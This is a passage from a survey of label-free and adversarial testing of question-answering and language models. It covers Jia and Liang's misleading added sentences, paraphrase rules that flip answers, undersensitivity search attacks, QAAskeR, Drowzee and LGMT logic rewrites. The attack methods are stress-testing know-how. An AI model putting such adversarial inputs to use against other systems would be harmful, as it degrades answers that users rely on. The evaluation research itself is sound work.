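They also looked inside several models. In the misleading scenes they examined, MDETR identified every object correctly and still gave the wrong answer, which suggests that its reasoning failed. TbD builds its program from the question alone, so the program did not change when the objects moved. In one example, its attention maps also stayed the same until the last step, when some attention spread to an irrelevant grey cube. For FiLM and SAN, the attention shifted in ways that could reflect a failure of either perception or reasoning. These few examples show that both kinds of failure are plausible, but not how common each is.

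With language models, researchers can also present the same information as text. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They counted only questions that a model could copy out perfectly from the picture, to rule out misread letters and digits as the cause of different answers. The share of questions with the same answer in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini.

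Part of this disagreement may have little to do with pictures. On a set of simple equations, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with text, 61.3% with the mixture and 62.0% with pictures, but gave the same answer in all three forms only 39.3% of the time. The form changed which problems it solved but had little effect on how many. Its answers might vary almost as much between three different wordings of the text, and testing this would show how much the pictures contribute.

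In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) replaced diagrams in physics and geometry problems with descriptions written by people. If a model fails with the diagram but succeeds with the description, it probably reasoned well enough but misread the diagram. With the descriptions, five models solved 33% to 58% of the geometry problems they had failed. In physics, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the problems it had failed, but the other four solved only 7% to 19%, so their main difficulty in physics was probably the reasoning. These rates may be slightly too high, since a model might solve some problems on a second attempt even with the diagram.

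The most detailed evidence comes from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which tested 16 models on objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. Each model saw two views of an object and had to count the blocks of each colour. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, the best model 7.2%, and Qwen3.5-27B 3%. A small separate network, called a probe, was then trained to predict the counts from the image data that enters Qwen's language model. It got every count right for 65% of the objects, so most of the information was available to the language model, which failed to use it.

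Training Qwen on 800 examples raised its score on the lists to 68.6%. The researchers then asked which colours were most common, which can be worked out from the counts. Qwen answered correctly for 35.0% of objects when it looked at the pictures, and for 74.2% when it received its own counts as text. Even for objects whose blocks it had counted perfectly, it answered correctly for only 40.8% from the pictures, compared with 99.4% from the written counts.

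These results make it risky to identify the cause of an error from the answer alone. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), Claude Opus 5 sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. It attributed 94% to misreading what a scene shows or missing what it implies, and the rest to drawing wrong conclusions from correct facts. But Claude was given only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. If Qwen reported three red blocks instead of four, a grader with the same information would probably call the error a misreading, even though the data that reached Qwen's language model may have contained the correct count.

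## What do label-free tests of question-answering systems find?

A program can compute the correct answer after every change to formal facts and rules or to a computer-drawn scene, but it can't do this reliably for a Wikipedia article. Testers of systems that answer questions about ordinary text have therefore asked people to check the altered inputs, or looked for answers that contradict one another.

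### Two attacks that relied on people

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added misleading sentences to paragraphs from SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. In one paragraph, John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, the neural network BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", even though the new sentence concerns a different player and game.

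A program drafted each sentence by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, choosing a fake answer, and combining the two into a statement. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowd workers then corrected each draft, and three others removed any that were ungrammatical or contradicted the correct answer. The attack tried all the remaining sentences and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

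Jia and Liang measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The average across 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. It fell to about 47 when they added one approved sentence at random instead of searching for the most damaging one. Human readers' score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random sentence, so the additions seldom misled them.

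Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, reworded the question and kept the paragraph unchanged. They produced paraphrases by automatically translating questions into other languages and back. When a paraphrase changed the model's answer from right to wrong, they looked for a general rule that would have the same effect on other questions, such as replacing "What is" with "What's". They discarded rules that often changed the meaning or produced unnatural questions. For instance, replacing every "What" with "Which" turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"

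One of the remaining rules, which only doubles the question mark, made BiDAF wrong on 3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When "How long is the Rhine?" gained a second question mark, the answer changed from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000". Other rules for BiDAF changed 1% to 2% of the correct answers. In a model that answers questions about pictures, four rules together changed more than 10%, including one that replaced "color" with "colour".

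Both attacks needed labels, as well as people to approve the added sentences or judge whether paraphrases kept their meaning.

### Asking a system about its own answer

*Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively* (Chen, Jin and Xie, 2021) introduces QAAskeR, a method for testing without labels. QAAskeR combines a question and the system's answer into a statement, then asks the system a new question whose answer follows from that statement. If the new answer doesn't fit the statement, at least one of the two answers should be wrong.

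QAAskeR's three relations differ in the types of question they use. An open question here is one that starts with a word such as "who" or "what". The examples below are invented and assume a passage stating that Ada Moss designed the Harwick lighthouse.

| Relation | Source question and the system's answer | Follow-up question | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to open | Who designed the Harwick lighthouse? Ada Moss | What did Ada Moss design? | The Harwick lighthouse |
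| Open to yes-or-no | Who designed the Harwick lighthouse? Ada Moss | Did Ada Moss design the Harwick lighthouse? | Yes |
| Yes-or-no to open | Did Tom Reed design the Harwick lighthouse? Yes | Who designed the Harwick lighthouse? | Tom Reed |

In the last row, the system has wrongly accepted Tom Reed as the designer. If it then answers "Ada Moss", the two answers conflict, and QAAskeR reports a violation without needing the correct answer. If it answers "Tom Reed", the two answers agree, and QAAskeR misses the mistake.

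Correct answers can conflict with the requirement too. If Ada Moss also designed a bridge, "the bridge" is a correct answer to the question in the first row, but it doesn't match the lighthouse.

In slides about *Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively*, Zhu (2022) explains that the method, QAAskeR, has to write sensible questions and recognise equivalent answers. A language model writes the open follow-up questions. To check them, QAAskeR turns each question and its expected answer back into a statement and compares the result with the original. To compare answers, it drops minor words, finds the closest match for each remaining word and averages the similarities. "The president of Egypt" and "Egyptian president" score (1 + 0.7443) / 2 ≈ 0.87. QAAskeR reports a violation if the score is below 0.6, so it accepts this pair.

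Chen, Jin and Xie write that QAAskeR "can reveal violations at over 80% of valid cases". Judging by Zhu's slides, this figure appears to be the share of reported violations that were valid, rather than how often the tested system failed. Two people independently inspected samples of at most 100 violations and called a violation valid if at least one of its two answers was wrong. Zhu reports that 80% were valid, which would make about one in five reported violations a false report.

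That system was UnifiedQA, a model designed to handle several types of question. In some of the real errors, it gave no answer to a question that had one. In others, its answer was the wrong kind for the question, left out information or included irrelevant content.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Question Answering Software with Context-Driven Question Generation*, found that earlier methods often produced unnatural follow-up questions, some of which combined unrelated topics. Those methods also started from existing questions, so they never tested parts of a passage that no question covered. Liu and colleagues' method, CQ2A, instead extracts a phrase or a relationship from the passage and has ChatGPT write questions with that answer. ChatGPT then answers the questions as a check on their quality.

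Liu and colleagues tested a newer version of UnifiedQA and report that CQ2A's true positive rate was 22.84% higher than that of an extended version of QAAskeR. CQ2A needs no human labels, but it uses the extracted phrase as the test oracle instead of a relation between two answers. A bad extraction or a badly written question can therefore make a right answer look wrong.

### Seventeen relations on four systems

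QAAskeR's relations can expose a contradiction but give little indication of its cause. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach for Assessing Question Answering Systems*, Tu, Jiang and Ding (2021) used 17 narrower relations to compare systems from a user's point of view. Four change the question, five the passage and eight the picture. They tested two text systems, one built on BiDAF and the other on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table shows the percentage violation rates.

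| Change | Requirement | BiDAF system | DistilBERT system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the question in capitals | Same answer | 65.1 | 91.1 |
| Write "B lower than A" for "A higher than B" | Same answer | 42.9 | 7.1 |
| Write "less fluent" for "more fluent" | Different answer | 93.0 | 3.5 |
| Ask about "Bob's Child" instead of the group Destiny's Child | Different answer | 87.0 | 68.5 |
| Put the passage in capitals | Same answer | 67.4 | 86.9 |
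| Reverse the order of the sentences | Same answer | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Add irrelevant sentences | Same answer | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Remove irrelevant sentences | Same answer | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Replace text that the question depends on | Different answer | 33.2 | 24.0 |

The DistilBERT system failed most often when text was changed to capital letters. When the passage is in capitals, a system that copies its answer from the passage returns capitals too, so a case-sensitive comparison could report a failure even though the answer is the same. But this can't explain the 91.1% failure rate for questions in capitals, because the passage was unchanged in those tests.

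The BiDAF system was much worse at comparisons than the DistilBERT system. It gave the same answer for "more fluent" and "less fluent" in 93.0% of tests, compared with 3.5% for DistilBERT. These rates may come from few tests, since they match 53 and 2 failures out of 57. The two systems' rates for "higher" and "lower" match 6 and 1 failures out of 14. Even when the DistilBERT system changed its answer, the new answer may have been wrong.

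Tu and colleagues also tested two visual systems, built on ViLBERT and Pythia. Putting questions in capitals changed the answer in 10.3% of tests for the ViLBERT system and 20.1% for the Pythia system, far less often than for the text systems. Changing the pictures had larger effects, with violation rates across the eight picture relations ranging from 32.1% to 81.1% for ViLBERT and from 20.9% to 66.4% for Pythia. The Pythia system did better on seven of the eight, so it would be the safer choice if the pictures vary but the questions are always in lower case.

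### When the answer should change but doesn't

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for cases where a model's answer stays the same after a change in meaning that should alter it. They call such a model undersensitive. For example, a passage about Destiny's Child doesn't answer a question about "Bob's Child", but both text systems usually kept their old answer.

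Welbl and colleagues tested a BERT model trained on SQuAD2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, so the model could reply that a passage contains no answer. In one passage, the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. BERT correctly gave "San Mateo" as the fort's new name, with a probability of 98%. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", BERT gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

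The attack replaces names with other names of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. If x is the original question, x′ the altered one and ŷ the model's original answer, the attack succeeds when

P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x)

The model must therefore repeat its old answer with more confidence than before. The search keeps the five most promising questions after each round of replacements. With up to 256 candidate replacements and six rounds, it can query the model up to 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 times for a single question.

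A small search, with 32 candidates and one round, succeeded on 34% of questions when it replaced names and on more than 60% when it replaced other words. A larger search raised these rates to more than half and up to 95%. Randomly altered questions would produce fewer failures.

Many of the altered questions were also faulty. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each type and judged 84% of the name replacements valid, but only 51% of the word replacements. Some invalid questions made no sense, such as "Who built the monks?", and others still had the original answer, as when "every year" replaced "annual". If 51% of all the word attacks were valid, the 95% success rate would correspond to real failures on about half the questions. The true share could be higher, because many questions had several successful attacks, so a question with a faulty attack may also have had a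 valid one.

### Questions derived from known facts

Reading-comprehension tests supply a passage that should settle the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, instead tested whether language models answer questions about the world correctly without one. Their tool, Drowzee, takes facts from sources such as Wikipedia and uses a logic program to derive new facts with rules like these:

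| Rule | Known facts | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Kyoto is in Japan | The claim that Kyoto is not in Japan is false |
| Symmetry | Haruki Murakami is not the same person as Haruki Uemura | Haruki Uemura is not the same person as Haruki Murakami |
| Inversion | Richard Brautigan is among Murakami's influences | Brautigan influenced Murakami |
| Transitivity | Murakami is in Kyoto, and Kyoto is in Japan | Murakami is in Japan |

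Drowzee can also chain the rules to create harder questions. One example question in its prompt is whether any films directed by James Cameron came out while Barack Obama was president. To answer it, a model has to combine the dates of Obama's presidency with the release date of *Avatar*. Templates turn each derived fact into a question with the answer "yes" and an opposite question with the answer "no".

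The questions need no human labels, but the expected answers are only as reliable as the facts behind them. Li, Li and colleagues illustrate negation with the statement that Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, but elsewhere in the paper they say he has never won it. If the false statement entered the fact base, Drowzee would mark a correct answer as wrong.

Drowzee also asks the model to list the facts it used. It turns them into a graph of people, things and relationships, and compares this with a graph of the known facts:

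similarity = number of shared items / number of different items in both graphs together

If one graph has three relationships, the other has four, and they share two, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Drowzee calculates one similarity score for the relationships and another for the people and things. If either score is below its threshold, Drowzee counts the response as a hallucination, the usual term for a fluent but false statement by a language model. It always counts a refusal as correct.

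The share of responses counted as hallucinations ranged from 24.7% to 59.8% across six language models. Li, Li and colleagues identified poor reasoning as the largest cause. The models had particular difficulty with questions about time and about material that was probably missing from their training data. These rates differ from the share of wrong "yes" or "no" answers because a response that gives the right answer but supports it with different true facts can fall below the threshold and count as a hallucination. A model that refuses every question also gets a perfect score.

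A wrong answer may also come from missing knowledge rather than faulty reasoning. A model that never encountered the fact about Brautigan and Murakami can't be expected to invert it. *Knowledge Graph Driven Inference Testing for Question Answering Software* (2024) describes a method for checking whether a system's answers are logically consistent. If a system answers that Murakami is in Kyoto and that Kyoto is in Japan, but also that Murakami is not in Japan, its answers conflict whether or not Murakami is actually in Kyoto.

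### Reworded exam questions

Research combining metamorphic testing with language models has grown rapidly since 2024, and Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 such studies. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, by Ul Haq and Cabot (2026), is a recent example. They gave 60 models 30 multiple-choice sample exams for professional software testers. Only an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash reached the required 65% on every exam.

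These sample exams are public, so the models might have memorised the answers. To check, Ul Haq and Cabot took questions that each model had answered correctly and altered them in six ways. A certified tester confirmed that the changes kept the underlying question the same. Each model answered 515 altered questions, about 86 for each type of change. The table shows the number of errors.

| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
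|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 3 | 8 |
| Add one neutral sentence | 4 | 7 |
| Add several neutral sentences | 5 | 8 |
| Reorder the options | 4 | 5 |
| Add irrelevant options | 5 | 7 |
| Replace every option with an irrelevant one and add "none of the above" | 12 | 8 |

GPT-5 answered 482 of the altered questions correctly, or 93.6%, and Gemini answered 471, or 91.5%. Since the models had answered all the original questions correctly, these percentages are also their consistent accuracy. GPT-5's error rate was highest, at about 14%, on the "None of the above" alteration. This alteration changes the correct option, so a model can't answer correctly by recalling the original answer.

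The remaining errors are weaker evidence of sensitivity to wording. Ul Haq and Cabot started only with questions that the models had got right, so random variation between runs could lower the scores but not raise them. GPT-5's answers could vary, so they ran it three times on the main exams and averaged its scores. Some of its 33 errors may therefore be due to random variation rather than the changes. Still, the results give little support to the idea that the models had only memorised the exams.

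### What the failures have in common

Many failures in older systems suggest that the systems were matching words in the question with words in the passage. Jia and Liang tested this by adding meaningless ten-word sequences to the passage, using a search to choose the words one at a time. When the search could use only common English words, the average F1 score of four models fell from 75.7 to 46.1. When it could also use words from the question, the score fell to 6.7.

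Tu and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Irrelevant sentences changed the BiDAF system's answers in only 2.1% of their tests. In Jia and Liang's experiment, adding one randomly chosen sentence written to resemble the question lowered a BiDAF model's F1 score from 75.5 to 45.7. The two studies used different measures and versions of BiDAF, but the gap suggests that a sentence's resemblance to the question matters more than its irrelevance. Word matching could also explain the answer about Robert Oppenheimer, because the altered question still mentions renaming and a Spanish attack. It does not explain the DNC's worst short-insertion failures, where sentences about rooms disrupted answers to questions about animals.

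Some systems' answers also depend on the form of a question. The visual model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested was trained on no questions starting with "Which". Changing "What" to "Which" before a noun, as in "Which color is the jet?", made 3.9% of its right answers wrong. UnifiedQA violated QAAskeR's relations more often when the follow-up question was of a different type from the source question. Zhu suggests that the model was fitted too closely to the question types common in each training data set, such as the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ.

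Either weakness can lead a system to contradict itself about a single fact. If it works out each answer from the words and form of the question, its answers to "Who designed the lighthouse?" and "Did Ada Moss design the lighthouse?" may disagree. Chen, Jin and Xie typed 20 open questions into Google, followed by the questions that QAAskeR derived from the answers, and found contradictions in five cases.

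## Do language models judge logically equivalent problems alike?

Methods such as QAAskeR generate their follow-up questions in ordinary English, where a small change of wording can accidentally change the meaning. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the premise "My car has four wheels" and the conclusion "I own a car". If a tester replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quad bike, so a model that changes its answer is right. The LGMT method makes each change in formal logic, where the laws of logic guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, before translating the result into English.

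### First-order logic and the procedure

First-order logic is a notation for statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them. If S means "is a social media application" and t is TikTok, then S(t) means "TikTok is a social media application". The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The "or" includes the case where both parts are true. ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "there is at least one x such that".

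Each problem consists of a list of premises, Γ, and a conclusion, q. The model must choose one of three verdicts. The correct verdict is "True" if the conclusion holds in every situation where all the premises hold, "False" if it fails in every such situation, and "Unknown" otherwise.

Two formulas are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same situations. For example, A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. The same goes for ¬A ∨ B, so a tester can swap one for the other without changing the correct verdict. Consistent renaming also preserves the verdict, because what follows from the premises doesn't depend on what the properties are called. If Γ′ and q′ are the rewritten premises and conclusion and f is the model, the metamorphic relation is

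f(Γ, q) = f(Γ′, q′)

LGMT starts from problems that exist both in English and as formulas. A program rewrites the formulas, and a language model translates the altered ones into English, with instructions not to simplify them or draw conclusions. Statements whose formulas haven't changed keep their original wording. The model under test then judges the two English versions separately, and a program compares the verdicts. LAVA needed a solver to recompute the answer after its edits, but LGMT doesn't, because none of its changes affect the answer.

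### One problem, four kinds of change

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their relations with a problem about TikTok. The premises are that all social media applications have chat features or video features, and that TikTok is a social media application. The conclusion is that TikTok has chat features or video features. With C for "has chat features" and V for "has video features", the formulas are:

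- Premise 1: ∀x (S(x) → (C(x) ∨ V(x)))
- Premise 2: S(t)
- Conclusion: C(t) ∨ V(t)

The correct verdict is "True", and it stays "True" after each of these changes:

| Group | Number of relations | Change to the TikTok problem | Result in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 10 | Premise 1 becomes ∀x (¬S(x) ∨ C(x) ∨ V(x)) | Every application either is not a social media application or has chat or video features |
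| Symbol | 2 | P, Q and R replace S, C and V, and a replaces t | Everything with property P has property Q or R, and a has property P, so a has property Q or R |
| Premise | 5 | Premise 2 comes first, or appears twice | The same sentences in a new order, or with one repeated |
| Conclusion | 3 | The conclusion becomes (C(t) ∨ V(t)) ∨ False | "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one" |

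Another formula relation moves a "not" inside a bracket, which turns "not both chat and video" into "no chat or no video". One symbol relation renames objects, and the other renames properties and relations. The remaining premise relations add an irrelevant statement, join two premises with "and", or split a premise that contains "and". The remaining conclusion relations join a true statement to the conclusion with "and", or negate the conclusion twice.

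### How often the verdicts differed

Zhou and colleagues took their source problems from three data sets, FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA. They sampled up to 200 pairs of source and follow-up problems per relation from 76,298 possible pairs, for a total of 3,091. One formula relation fitted none of the problems, so the results cover 19 of the 20. Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) released the method as software in a later paper, also called *LGMT*, and reported that 2,673 of the pairs came from FOLIO.

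Six models judged the pairs after an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives percentages of pairs.

| Model | Violation rate | Source verdict correct | Consistent accuracy | Same wrong verdict twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.84 | 73.53 | 60.97 | 18.19 |
| o4-mini | 22.06 | 69.36 | 56.20 | 21.74 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.72 | 69.91 | 55.65 | 19.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.43 | 65.38 | 52.38 | 22.19 |
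| GPT-5.2 | 26.76 | 73.34 | 56.84 | 16.40 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.44 | 72.44 | 56.71 | 13.85 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude were almost equally accurate on the source problems, but Claude's consistent accuracy was four percentage points higher. GPT-5.2 went from a right verdict to a wrong one on 16.50% of pairs. On another 10.26%, it went from a wrong verdict to a different one, which may also have been wrong. The changes to the problems therefore made more of its verdicts wrong than they corrected. For Llama 3.3, the corresponding shares were 13.01% and 12.42%, so the changes may have corrected nearly as many verdicts as they made wrong.

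Changes to the conclusion produced the highest average violation rate, 33.78%, followed by renaming at 33.06%, changes to formulas at 24.81% and changes to premises at 16.33%. Premise changes had the lowest violation rate for every model, from 10.6% for Claude to 21.9% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Adding a false alternative to the conclusion, as in the TikTok example, caused violations in 37.50% of pairs on average and 53% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Among the formula relations with a full sample of 200 pairs, moving or removing negations had the highest violation rate, 32.25%. Other formula relations had very small samples, such as the 15 pairs for removing statements that are true or false by their form alone.

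Reordering the premises does not change the wording of any sentence, yet it caused violations in 14.83% of pairs. An unknown part of these violations is due to random variation, which Zheng and colleagues note can persist even on settings meant to prevent it.

### Worked examples and step-by-step prompts

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with three other prompts. One asked for only the verdict, another added worked examples, and the third combined worked examples with the instruction to reason step by step. Each cell gives the violation rate and then consistent accuracy, both in per cent.

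| Model | Verdict alone | Step by step | Examples | Examples and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.5 / 61.6 | 20.8 / 61.0 | 19.2 / 65.7 | 17.2 / 69.9 |
| o4-mini | 22.1 / 55.3 | 22.1 / 56.2 | 22.4 / 63.8 | 21.8 / 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.3 / 56.3 | 24.7 / 55.7 | 20.0 / 59.3 | 26.0 / 58.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.5 / 55.7 | 25.4 / 52.4 | 19.8 / 58.1 | 23.1 / 58.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.1 / 53.6 | 26.8 / 56.8 | 23.7 / 50.5 | 18.6 / 63.3 |
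| DeepSeek Reasoner | 20.7 / 49.9 | 29.4 / 56.7 | 26.1 / 61.9 | 20.5 / 69.8 |

The step-by-step instruction on its own raised the violation rate of five models and left o4-mini's unchanged. Zhou and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives errors more chances to spread. Combining the instruction with examples gave the best consistent accuracy for every model except DeepSeek Chat, which did slightly better with examples alone.

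DeepSeek Reasoner's results show why the violation rate can mislead. When the model reasoned step by step, its violation rate rose from 20.7% to 29.4%, but its consistent accuracy also rose, from 49.9% to 56.7%. The share of pairs on which it gave the same wrong verdict twice fell from 29.4% to 13.9%. Many of the new violations therefore replaced consistent errors, which the test could not detect. The ranking of the models also depends on the prompt. When the models gave only a verdict, all six violation rates were between 20.5% and 23.1%.

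### What the audit could miss

To estimate how many violations were false reports, Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 360 of the 4,613 violations from the six models. GPT-5.4 checked whether the English of each follow-up problem matched its formulas and flagged 54 cases. People then examined only those 54. The audit found four mistranslations and one verdict that the program had misread, for a total of five false reports in 360, or about 1.4%.

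Nobody read the other 306 cases, so this figure assumes that GPT-5.4 overlooked no mistranslation. Its many false alarms suggest that it was cautious, but they don't show how many errors it missed. It can also make mistakes on the kind of sentence it had to check. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tested it on sets of five related questions, some with several negations stacked together. GPT-5.4 answered all five correctly in only 50% of the stacked-negation sets without a reasoning phase, compared with 94% at high reasoning effort.

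More seriously, the audit compared the follow-up text with the follow-up formulas but never compared the source text with the source formulas. If a source formula misstates its sentence, the follow-up problem inherits the mistake, and the two English versions are no longer equivalent.

This seems to have happened in a case that Zhou and colleagues present as a typical failure. The source problem includes the premise that a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms" and enough facts to conclude that supervised learning was used. The tested model correctly answered "True". LGMT then replaced the names of the properties and relations with labels such as Pre1 and Pre5. The premise about training became a rule that if the summarisation model has relation Pre5 to something, that thing has property Pre1. In other words, anything used to train the model is a machine learning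 algorithm.

Neither the rule nor the other premises state that anything was used to train the model. But the conclusion requires at least one such thing to exist, so it no longer follows. The tested model answered "Unknown" for this reason. Both of its verdicts were correct, so the reported violation is false. The audit would not have caught this error, because the follow-up text matches its formulas.

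Faulty formulas are common in FOLIO. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, inspected 275 problems from its validation set and found incorrect formulas in 42.5%. The notation was faulty in 10.5% of the problems, and a well-formed formula had the wrong meaning in 32%. The verdicts that a solver derived from the original formulas differed from the data set's labels 18% of the time. *LINC* (2023) had already excluded 22 of 204 validation problems, eight of them because the formulas and the label disagreed.

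Zhou and colleagues removed FOLIO problems whose formulas a program couldn't read, but this check doesn't catch formulas with the wrong meaning. Brunello and colleagues checked only the validation set, so the error rate among the problems in LGMT may differ. But they warn that the other parts may contain the same kinds of error.

These errors matter only for statements that LGMT translates. Reordering premises involves no translation, so faulty formulas cannot cause false reports in that test. Renaming properties can involve translating the whole problem, as it did in the machine learning case. Faulty formulas may therefore explain some of the difference between the violation rates for reordering (14.83%) and renaming (34.03%). Measuring their effect would require comparing the source sentences with their formulas for a sample of the reported violations.

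### Is the English too odd?

Wording can carry hints that formal logic ignores, and a model that changes its verdict on a logically equivalent problem may be responding to them. For example, a person who hears that TikTok has chat or video features "or five times five equals one" may suspect a joke. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a negated question such as "Is it not correct that…?" can encourage a model to agree with the person asking.

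The added arithmetic can also make the correct verdict debatable. This doesn't happen in the TikTok example, because the first part of the conclusion follows from the premises, which makes the whole statement true. But if the premises rule out the original conclusion, making the correct verdict "False", the extended conclusion is false only if five times five doesn't equal one, and no premise states this. A model that relies strictly on the premises could defensibly answer "Unknown". The same is true when LGMT uses "and" to add a true piece of arithmetic to a conclusion that follows from the premises. A fairer test would leave out such cases or state the arithmetic as a premise.

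Odd arithmetic cannot explain all the violations, since double negation involves no arithmetic and still caused violations in 33.42% of pairs. Gu and Chen also found failures with shorter, more natural sentences, which they checked by hand. In one question, the premises are that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and the model must decide whether the ground is wet. Another version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, which is logically equivalent and says that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining.

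GPT-5.4-mini, without a reasoning phase, answered both the original and the contrapositive version correctly in 72.4% of cases. When Gu and Chen changed the sentence to the passive voice, which keeps its logical form, the model answered both versions correctly in 98.7% of cases. For the larger GPT-5.4, the figures were 93.8% and 98.7%. Logical form therefore mattered even in plain English, but much less for GPT-5.4.

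### Does renaming only take away useful knowledge?

Replacing "TikTok" and "social media application" with a and P prevents a model from using facts it has learned about them. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews evidence that both people and language models tend to accept believable conclusions whether or not they follow from the premises. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), earlier research found that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on the subject, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world.

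Whether this knowledge helps depends on the rules of the test. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, Tom is a citizen of Lawton Park, a neighbourhood in Seattle, and the conclusion to be judged is that he is a citizen of Washington. The expected verdict is "Unknown", because no premise states that Seattle is in Washington. A model that uses its knowledge of geography would answer "True". If renaming hid the places, the model might correctly switch to "Unknown". The changed verdict would be a real violation, but it would occur because the model had added a true fact, which most users would want it to do.

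Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the wording of logic problems about the order of people in a line. A program puts 4 to 1,024 people in a random order and describes each neighbouring pair, for example "Amy is in front of Bob". The model is asked whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind". It answered "yes" to 78% of the left–right questions, although "yes" was correct for half. Both pairs of words are familiar and the people are fictional, so a loss of world knowledge cannot explain the difference.

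Invented words caused trouble only in some cases. Qwen3.5-27B answered 87.1% of questions correctly when the people were "more zorbic" or "less zorbic" than each other, where "more" and "less" already show how to reverse the comparison. With the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", it answered only 54.6% of reworded questions correctly, close to guessing, even though the prompt stated that the two were opposites.

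In Pashby's family problems, the gap between ordinary and invented words almost disappeared once the models could write out their reasoning. The models in LGMT also reasoned step by step, yet renaming still caused violations in about a third of pairs. LGMT's problems are more varied, but the contrast suggests that unfamiliar names only partly explain the violations. LGMT's renamed problems also replace ordinary sentences with phrases such as "for all x, if x has property Pre1", and they inherit any faulty formulas.

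### The order of the premises

Before LGMT, researchers had found that the order of premises affects language models. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models facts about a person called Alice and rules such as "If fum, then wozz". The model had to prove a conclusion, which required between 4 and 12 rules, and its answer counted as correct only if every step was valid.

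They measured how closely the order of the rules followed the proof with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

If a proof uses rules 1, 2 and 3 and the problem lists them as 1, 3, 2, two pairs are in proof order and one is reversed, so τ = 1/3. τ is 1 when all the rules are in proof order and −1 when they are in the reverse order. The table shows accuracy in per cent on problems that need 12 rules for the proof and contain no irrelevant rules.

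| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared. When the next rule didn't yet apply, they often invented the missing fact. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were in proof order and in 30% when the order was reversed. Adding irrelevant rules increased the effect of order.

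Order also mattered in arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half the rest, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills, ending up with 240 bills. Chen and colleagues moved the sentence about the lost bills to the end but kept the words "while getting home", so the answer stayed the same. The models subtracted the 10 bills last, and one answered 290. Across 220 such problems, GPT-4-turbo failed on 10.1% of the reordered versions of problems it had solved in their original order, and GPT-3.5-turbo on 35.1%. These rates are probably higher than they would be with random reordering, because Chen and colleagues used a program to search for orders that made a model fail.

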